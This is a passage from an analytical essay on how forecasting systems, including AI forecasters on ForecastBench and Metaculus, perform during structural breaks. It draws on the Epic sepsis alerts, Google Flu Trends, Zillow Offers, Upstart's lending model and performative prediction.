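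Seeing the price raised the median Brier Index of the institute's baseline models from 51.5 to 68.1. Repeating the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. But Cassi and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, both scored about five points higher, so copying alone can't explain their results.

A forecaster that relies on the market price will notice a break when traders do. That may be fast enough where many people trade, but a company worried about one of its suppliers has no market price to consult. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system forecast US interest rate decisions about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. The test was a replay of past decisions, though. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these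 decisions, but it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

AI forecasts can still contain information that market prices lack. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than using the market alone.

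### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's other main objection is that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the two groups answered entirely different questions, so the comparison is an extrapolation. The company adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them.

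The extrapolation assumes that the superforecasters' advantage over the market has stayed the same since 2024. On the 57 market questions from that round with known outcomes, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. If traders now use AI and would score 0.085 on similar questions, while the superforecasters would still score 0.083, the superforecasters' adjusted score would be −0.002 instead of −0.017. If the superforecasters have also improved, perhaps by using AI, their advantage could be larger than in 2024. Either change would be a structural break in the benchmark itself, which no adjustment based on the 2024 forecasts can detect.

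The published scores have already caused this kind of confusion. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus traced the fall to C, the market's average Brier score, which rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. Everyone on the leaderboard has the same C on a given date, so the rise did not cause Cassi to overtake the superforecasters, but it makes comparing an April score with an August score meaningless.

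The institute had acknowledged in its announcement that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for quantiles of a numerical outcome. Good Judgment replied that another single round would only postpone the problem. The institute appears not to have published results from the new round by early December.

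### Bots against professionals

Each season, Metaculus has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which keeps its human benchmark current. It selects these forecasters for their records on the platform and hides their forecasts from the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't affect which bots are chosen.

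The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 70% to the actual outcome, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 69.8%. Wilson lists the averages for every season with such a comparison.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant difference |
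|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (p = 0.935) |

The gap between the professionals and the bots had nearly closed by spring, so Good Judgment was out of date when it wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had led every season "by a large margin". The best individual professionals still have an edge. In a summer ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. In the separate Metaculus Cup, a bot was first on August 20 and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen.

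The average gap between bots and professionals can be small even if the bots fail badly during a structural break. Suppose the teams share 100 questions, and one asks about a sudden bank failure, to which the professionals give 10% and the bots 2%. If the bank fails, the bots score −161 on that question. This lowers their average by 1.6 points, about six times the gap in summer 2026. The ranking can therefore depend on whether a season includes one such event.

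### When everyone is wrong together

Relative scores can also hide a failure that all the forecasters share. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each, and AI solved one within months. Two forecasters who both gave 5% would each have a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible, but their head-to-head score would be zero, a tie.

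ForecastBench's adjustment has the same weakness. Suppose the market gives an event a 5% chance, a forecaster gives it 6%, and it happens. The adjusted score is 0.884 − 0.903 = −0.019, which is slightly better than the superforecasters' average, even though the forecaster thought the event almost as unlikely as the market did. Matching human forecasters therefore doesn't show how accurate an AI is during a break unless the humans' accuracy is also reported.

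AI forecasters may be especially likely to be wrong on the same questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) had six language models answer 3,000 past Polymarket questions without search tools. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those resolved from the end of June 2025. Most of the later questions fell after the four Claude models' training data ended. If models make the same mistakes about new events, agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

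### Thousands of questions, few breaks

By August 2026, ForecastBench had 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, but they covered only about 3,000 distinct questions because hundreds of systems answered the same ones. If a war or a banking crisis affects many of those questions at once, their outcomes are not independent, so they provide even less evidence about how well systems forecast during breaks.

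A standard formula shows by how much. Suppose n questions fall into groups of m, and the scores within each group have a correlation of r. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. If one shock moves 100 questions and the correlation is 0.3, this gives 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. More questions about the same shock barely help. With 10,000 of them the effective number is still 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/r.

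Suppose a forecaster's Brier scores on the 100 questions average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the questions were independent, a 95% interval for its average performance in such conditions would run from about 0.24 to 0.36. With an effective sample of 3.3, the upper end is about 0.63 and the lower end is below zero, so the data are consistent with both excellent and terrible forecasting. An evaluator with a single shock can't estimate r, because that requires comparing scores from several shocks.

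Milder correlations matter too. Dominus's intervals come from resampling questions one at a time, which treats the questions as independent. If the superforecasters' 57 questions came in related groups of three with a correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 36 independent questions. The interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market would then be about a quarter wider and would include zero, so the advantage would no longer be statistically significant.

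No published contest appears to have scored AI forecasters separately across a real shock of 2025 or 2026. ForecastBench publishes its processed forecasts, so researchers could attempt this with existing data, though a single shock would give them only a few effective observations.

### Which questions people ask

Most contest questions close within weeks or months because organizers need outcomes soon, and this reduces the evidence further. If a major break comes about once every five years, a three-month question has about a 5% chance of spanning one, while a five-year question has a 63% chance. A large set of short questions can show how forecasters recover after a break, but it seldom tests whether anyone could predict the break years ahead.

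Forecasters also tend to score well on questions that resolve soon by expecting little to change. Metaculus reminds its own bots, in their standard prompt, to give extra weight to the status quo. On ForecastBench, about half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled.

Some questions also have little to do with breaks that matter. Alur and colleagues object to questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings, and Good Judgment cites one about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The mix of subjects can affect results more than the choice of model. In the Polymarket test, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, while the overall scores of the four Claude models differed by less than 0.01.

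Yes-or-no questions can also hide how far a forecast misses, as they did for epidemics that stopped growing. The institute's planned quantile questions would help. Metaculus already asks for full distributions on many numerical questions, but its system rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range. The bots therefore aren't penalized for their very worst numerical forecasts, though a real user would still bear the consequences of relying on them.

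### Nowcasting the American economy

Economic statistics offer a steadier supply of important live questions. A nowcast estimates a figure for the current or latest period before the official release. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (August 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had four language models with web search nowcast 16 US indicators every hour. The official figures came out between December 2025 and May 2026.

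Their main score gives more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. For each release, they used the difference between a model's nowcast and the consensus of professional economists to predict how share prices would react. They then compared the squared errors of these predictions with those of the consensus, which predicts no reaction:

(consensus error − model error) / (consensus error + model error).

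A score of zero means a model matched the consensus forecast, and a positive score means it did better. GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three models scored somewhat lower. The models did well on production and housing but badly on prices. Consumer prices, another price index and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. The weakness on prices is a concern for anyone relying on these models during a price surge like that of 2021.

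The closest thing to a live shock in the study came in April 2026. On April 8, a report showed an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks, and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting warned of inflation risks. Within hours, GPT-5 raised its estimate of March's consumer price inflation from about 2.7% to about 3%, close to the figure published two days later. Because March was already over, this shows that the model corrected its estimate quickly, not that it foresaw the change. It is also a single case that Zhao and colleagues picked out afterwards.

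Hourly forecasts do not solve the shortage of independent outcomes. In a second test, which simulated bets on the indicators, GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on one quarter's economic growth, but they all depended on the same data release. If the correlation between the bets were 0.95, together they would carry about as much information as one independent bet. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of releases is a main limitation.

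A later experiment, in July and August 2026, compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team of agents that checked one another's work. The team scored +0.020 and the single agent −0.080, partly because the team stayed closer to the consensus. On a scale where actual departures from the consensus averaged 0.62, the team predicted departures averaging 0.26 and the single agent 0.97. Staying near the consensus improves scores when surprises are small and hard to predict, but if a break made the consensus badly wrong, a system that did this would miss most of the change.

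### Scores that go out of date

Even a fair contest measures past performance, so anyone who relies on its result is predicting that the system will do as well in future. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum tested how best to make that prediction. They took 12 benchmarks, with material ranging from news and patents to medical research, and divided each into periods by date. They scored 19 open models on each period, then used each model's earlier scores to predict its score in the next period.

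Older scores were worse predictors. Using only the latest score, rather than averaging all past scores, reduced the average error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. For monthly scores, time-series methods such as Chronos-2 did even better. Better predictions also helped people choose a model. With yearly data, the methods that took dates into account roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two percentage points less accurate than the best available one.

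Using the latest score as the forecast works here for the same reason that repeating the last value works after a location shift, and it has the same limits. Metaculus's bots suddenly improved in spring 2026. Using the Q2 2025 score to predict that season's gap between bots and professionals would have given an error of 18.8 points, compared with 13.2 for the average of all four earlier seasons. For summer 2026, using the spring score would have given an error of 1.0 point, compared with 11.6 for the average of all earlier seasons.

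Thomas and colleagues found that scores mostly lost their predictive value gradually, and their benchmarks test tasks such as classification and answering questions, so the study did not measure how a break affects a forecasting system. Trends in contest scores can also mislead. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through past results and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The institute announced that AI had reached parity ten months before the central date.

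## Prediction systems in use when conditions changed

Live contests have so far revealed little about structural breaks, but hospitals and companies use prediction systems for years, and some of these systems were in use when a break occurred.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020.

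In the eight weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 9% or 10% of patients a day. Three weeks after the first case it flagged 21%. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the cancellations alone can't explain the increase in the alert rate. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been a rate of only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from a rise in the number of patients with high scores.

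The University of Michigan paused sepsis alerts from a prediction model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A co-author chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off.

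Wong and colleagues are more cautious because they did not measure the model's accuracy. Many of the flagged patients may have been in real danger, since over a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The alert counts are therefore consistent with either sicker patients under the old rule or a change in the rule itself.

The model also performed poorly before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases in a study of almost 40,000 hospitalizations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. A review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, reports that only 12% of its positive predictions were correct in independent validation, which would mean that most of its alerts were already false before the pandemic increased their number.

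Unlike the calibration monitors described earlier, a simple count of alerts doesn't require data on each outcome. The share of patients flagged reached 11% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third. Hospitals could have used such a count to detect that something had changed, though not to tell whether the alerts had become less accurate.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's software searched 50 million common queries for those that had best tracked the CDC's figures since 2003, and kept about 45. The model did about as well on a season left out of the fitting as on the others, but all the data came from ordinary winter flu seasons.

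| Period | Flu Trends estimate | CDC figure |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the spring 2009 wave, original model | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Week of September 20, 2009, original model | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Same week, updated model | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Week of January 1, 2012 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Week of January 13, 2013 | 10.6% | 4.5% |

A new flu virus, H1N1, spread through the United States in spring 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the original Google Flu Trends model missed this wave. Its estimate of illness above normal levels was only 3% of the CDC's figure.

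In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) traced the error to a change in how people searched. Queries about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and during the pandemic people made fewer of them than the earlier relationship between searches and flu implied. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the illness closely. The model was vulnerable from the start because winter data could not show which queries would also track a summer outbreak.

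Google replaced its Flu Trends model on September 24, 2009, about five months after the outbreak began. For the first wave, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model's, but this is weak evidence of improvement because Google had fitted the new model to that wave. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and Olson and colleagues found that the new model followed its course closely but underestimated its total size by 26%.

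They also warn against relying on correlation, which doesn't measure how close the estimates are to the true figures. Estimates of 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2% would correlate perfectly with true figures of 2%, 4% and 6%.

In the winter of 2012–13, the updated model made the opposite error, overestimating flu. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, attributes this to news coverage that led worried people to search for flu. Google had designed its filter for sudden spikes in searches to handle bursts of a few days, but this surge lasted all season. Google had also not updated the model since 2009. Retraining it on data up to 2012 would have lowered the January 2013 estimate from 10.6% to 8.2%, removing about 40% of the error.

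Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the overestimates. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, a period that included a winter without unusual coverage. They suspect that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible, which would mean that Google helped cause the break in its own data.

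Google's overestimates of flu went on for 18 months before the problem became public, even though the CDC published the correct figures every week. At the start of 2012 the estimate was 65% too high, but there was so little flu that the error in percentage points was a fifth of what it would be a year later. Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* reported the problem in February 2013, and Google introduced a new version that September.

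The new version still overestimated the next season's peak by about 30%. Lazer and colleagues found that a model reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.085 percentage points by combining Google's estimates with the latest CDC figures and the model's own latest known error, a form of intercept correction. The national improvement was not statistically significant over 30 weeks, but the improvement across regions was. Google Research's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced in August 2015 that the company would stop running the public site and give its search data to health researchers.

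Google's summary of its record also left out the first failure. Copeland and colleagues write that the largest national error between the launch and the 2012–13 season was 1.13 percentage points, but the original model had missed the spring 2009 peak by at least 1.2 points. The summary apparently uses the updated model's estimates for those months, which had replaced the original ones on Google's website.

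### Zillow's home purchases

The property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes through a program called Zillow Offers. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying program and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

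This failure is hard to classify. Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices, and said on Zillow's earnings call that forecasts had missed in both directions by more than the company had thought possible. That suggests larger or more variable errors rather than a single location shift. But according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Zillow had paused purchases in mid-October and at first blamed a lack of operating capacity. Zillow also reported delays in renovating and reselling homes, which would have exposed it to price changes for longer.

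Larger errors can cause losses even if forecasts are right on average, because homeowners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose a company offers to buy homes worth $400,000 each, and half its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If every owner with a high offer accepts but only half of those with a low one do, the company overpays by an average of about $6,700 per home it buys. If the errors double and owners respond in the same way, it overpays by about $13,300. The company overpays even before a break, and a break that increases its errors increases the loss.

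The long horizon also delayed the discovery of mistakes. At that quarter's rate of purchases, a company that resold each home after three months would buy almost 10,000 more before learning what the first one would sell for.

RISMedia reports that Zillow's rival Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter and kept expanding. This suggests that market conditions alone did not force Zillow to close its program, but the number of purchases doesn't show whether Opendoor forecast prices better than Zillow did.

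### A lender's false alarm

More recently, Upstart's AI models made the opposite mistake and reacted too strongly. The models decide which loan applications to approve and at what interest rate. In the third quarter of 2025, they detected signs of rising risk in the economy, approved fewer loans and raised rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% (Upstart, *UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025), and the warning signs then faded.

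Upstart's chief executive, David Girouard, said the company's AI model was "maybe overreacting" but argued that this was better than underreacting. The model's caution limited lending. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart made $2.9 billion in loans, compared with the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and that its shares fell 14.8%.

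Robust forecasting devices carry the same risk. Upstart's technology chief, Paul Gu, attributed the episode partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and sampling noise. He said a new calibration method should halve the unwanted monthly swings. Unless the method is also better at separating noise from real shifts, it will make the model slower to react to a real downturn.

Upstart's account is first-hand, but the company has an interest in calling the episode a "speed bump". Whether the caution was a mistake depends partly on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody can observe.

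### Policies and forecasts that change behavior

In these cases, most of the change came from outside the forecasting system. A break can also happen when people respond to a policy or to the forecast itself.

The economist Robert Lucas described the first problem in 1976, in what economists now call the Lucas critique. People base their decisions partly on the policies they expect, so a change in policy can alter the relations that economists estimated under the old one. Suppose that

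unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with every figure in percent. While people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation brings unemployment down to 4%. A model fitted to such years would forecast that permanent inflation of 4% will keep unemployment at 4%. But once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. The equation still holds, but the relation the model had learned, between inflation and unemployment alone, has shifted.

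The second problem is performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by deploying a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses the example of a medical warning. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and treatment prevents half the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model looks overconfident. If its developers retrain it on these outcomes, it will give similar patients a 20% risk, and doctors may stop treating people who need treatment.

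The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this feedback made reliable economic forecasts impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the reply by later scholars that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes, as long as outcomes change continuously with forecasts. Suppose a road will have a delay of

40 − 0.5f

minutes when the forecast delay is f, because a longer forecast persuades more drivers to avoid the road. A forecast of 40 minutes produces a delay of 20. If the forecaster predicts the latest delay each time, the next forecasts are 20, 30, 25 and 27.5, and they settle at 26.7, where forecast and outcome agree. If drivers respond twice as strongly, so that the delay is 40 − f, an accurate forecast of 20 still exists. But a forecaster who starts at 40 and keeps updating in this way will alternate between 0 and 40 forever. In the forecaster's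 data, every update would look like a new structural break.

Even perfectly accurate forecasts may not be good ones. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, regardless of how predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a trusted forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it will survive may keep depositors calm. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a Brier score would not distinguish between them.

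Both Google and Zillow faced some feedback of this kind. In 2008 the New York Times published one of the queries in the Flu Trends model, and Copeland and colleagues saw searches for it rise immediately. That changed the model's input without changing the amount of flu. Zillow's public price estimates directly affect home sale prices, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), though this does not show that the effect caused Zillow's losses in 2021.

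### How much case histories can prove

Failures attract more attention than successes, so these cases can't show how often systems fail during a structural break. The pause at Michigan is well known, but Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients flagged changed less consistently at smaller hospitals. Even Flu Trends had a partial success in autumn 2009, when its updated model tracked the pandemic's second wave.

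The causes of a system's errors are also hard to separate. In the spring of 2020, hospitals had a new disease, fewer routine patients and sicker patients at the same time. In 2009, the flu virus, the time of year it spread and people's search habits all differed from the training data. The operators' explanations help, but Google, Zillow and Upstart each had a reputation to protect, which may have shaped theirs.

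Most of these cases also lack a second system that operated under the same conditions. Flu Trends is the exception, because researchers could compare it with a simple projection from the CDC's older figures. In the 30 weeks after the 2013 update, Flu Trends was not significantly more accurate than that projection.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* retrospectively tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019, alongside models trained on newer data. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. A hospital using the model could easily overlook a decline of that size.
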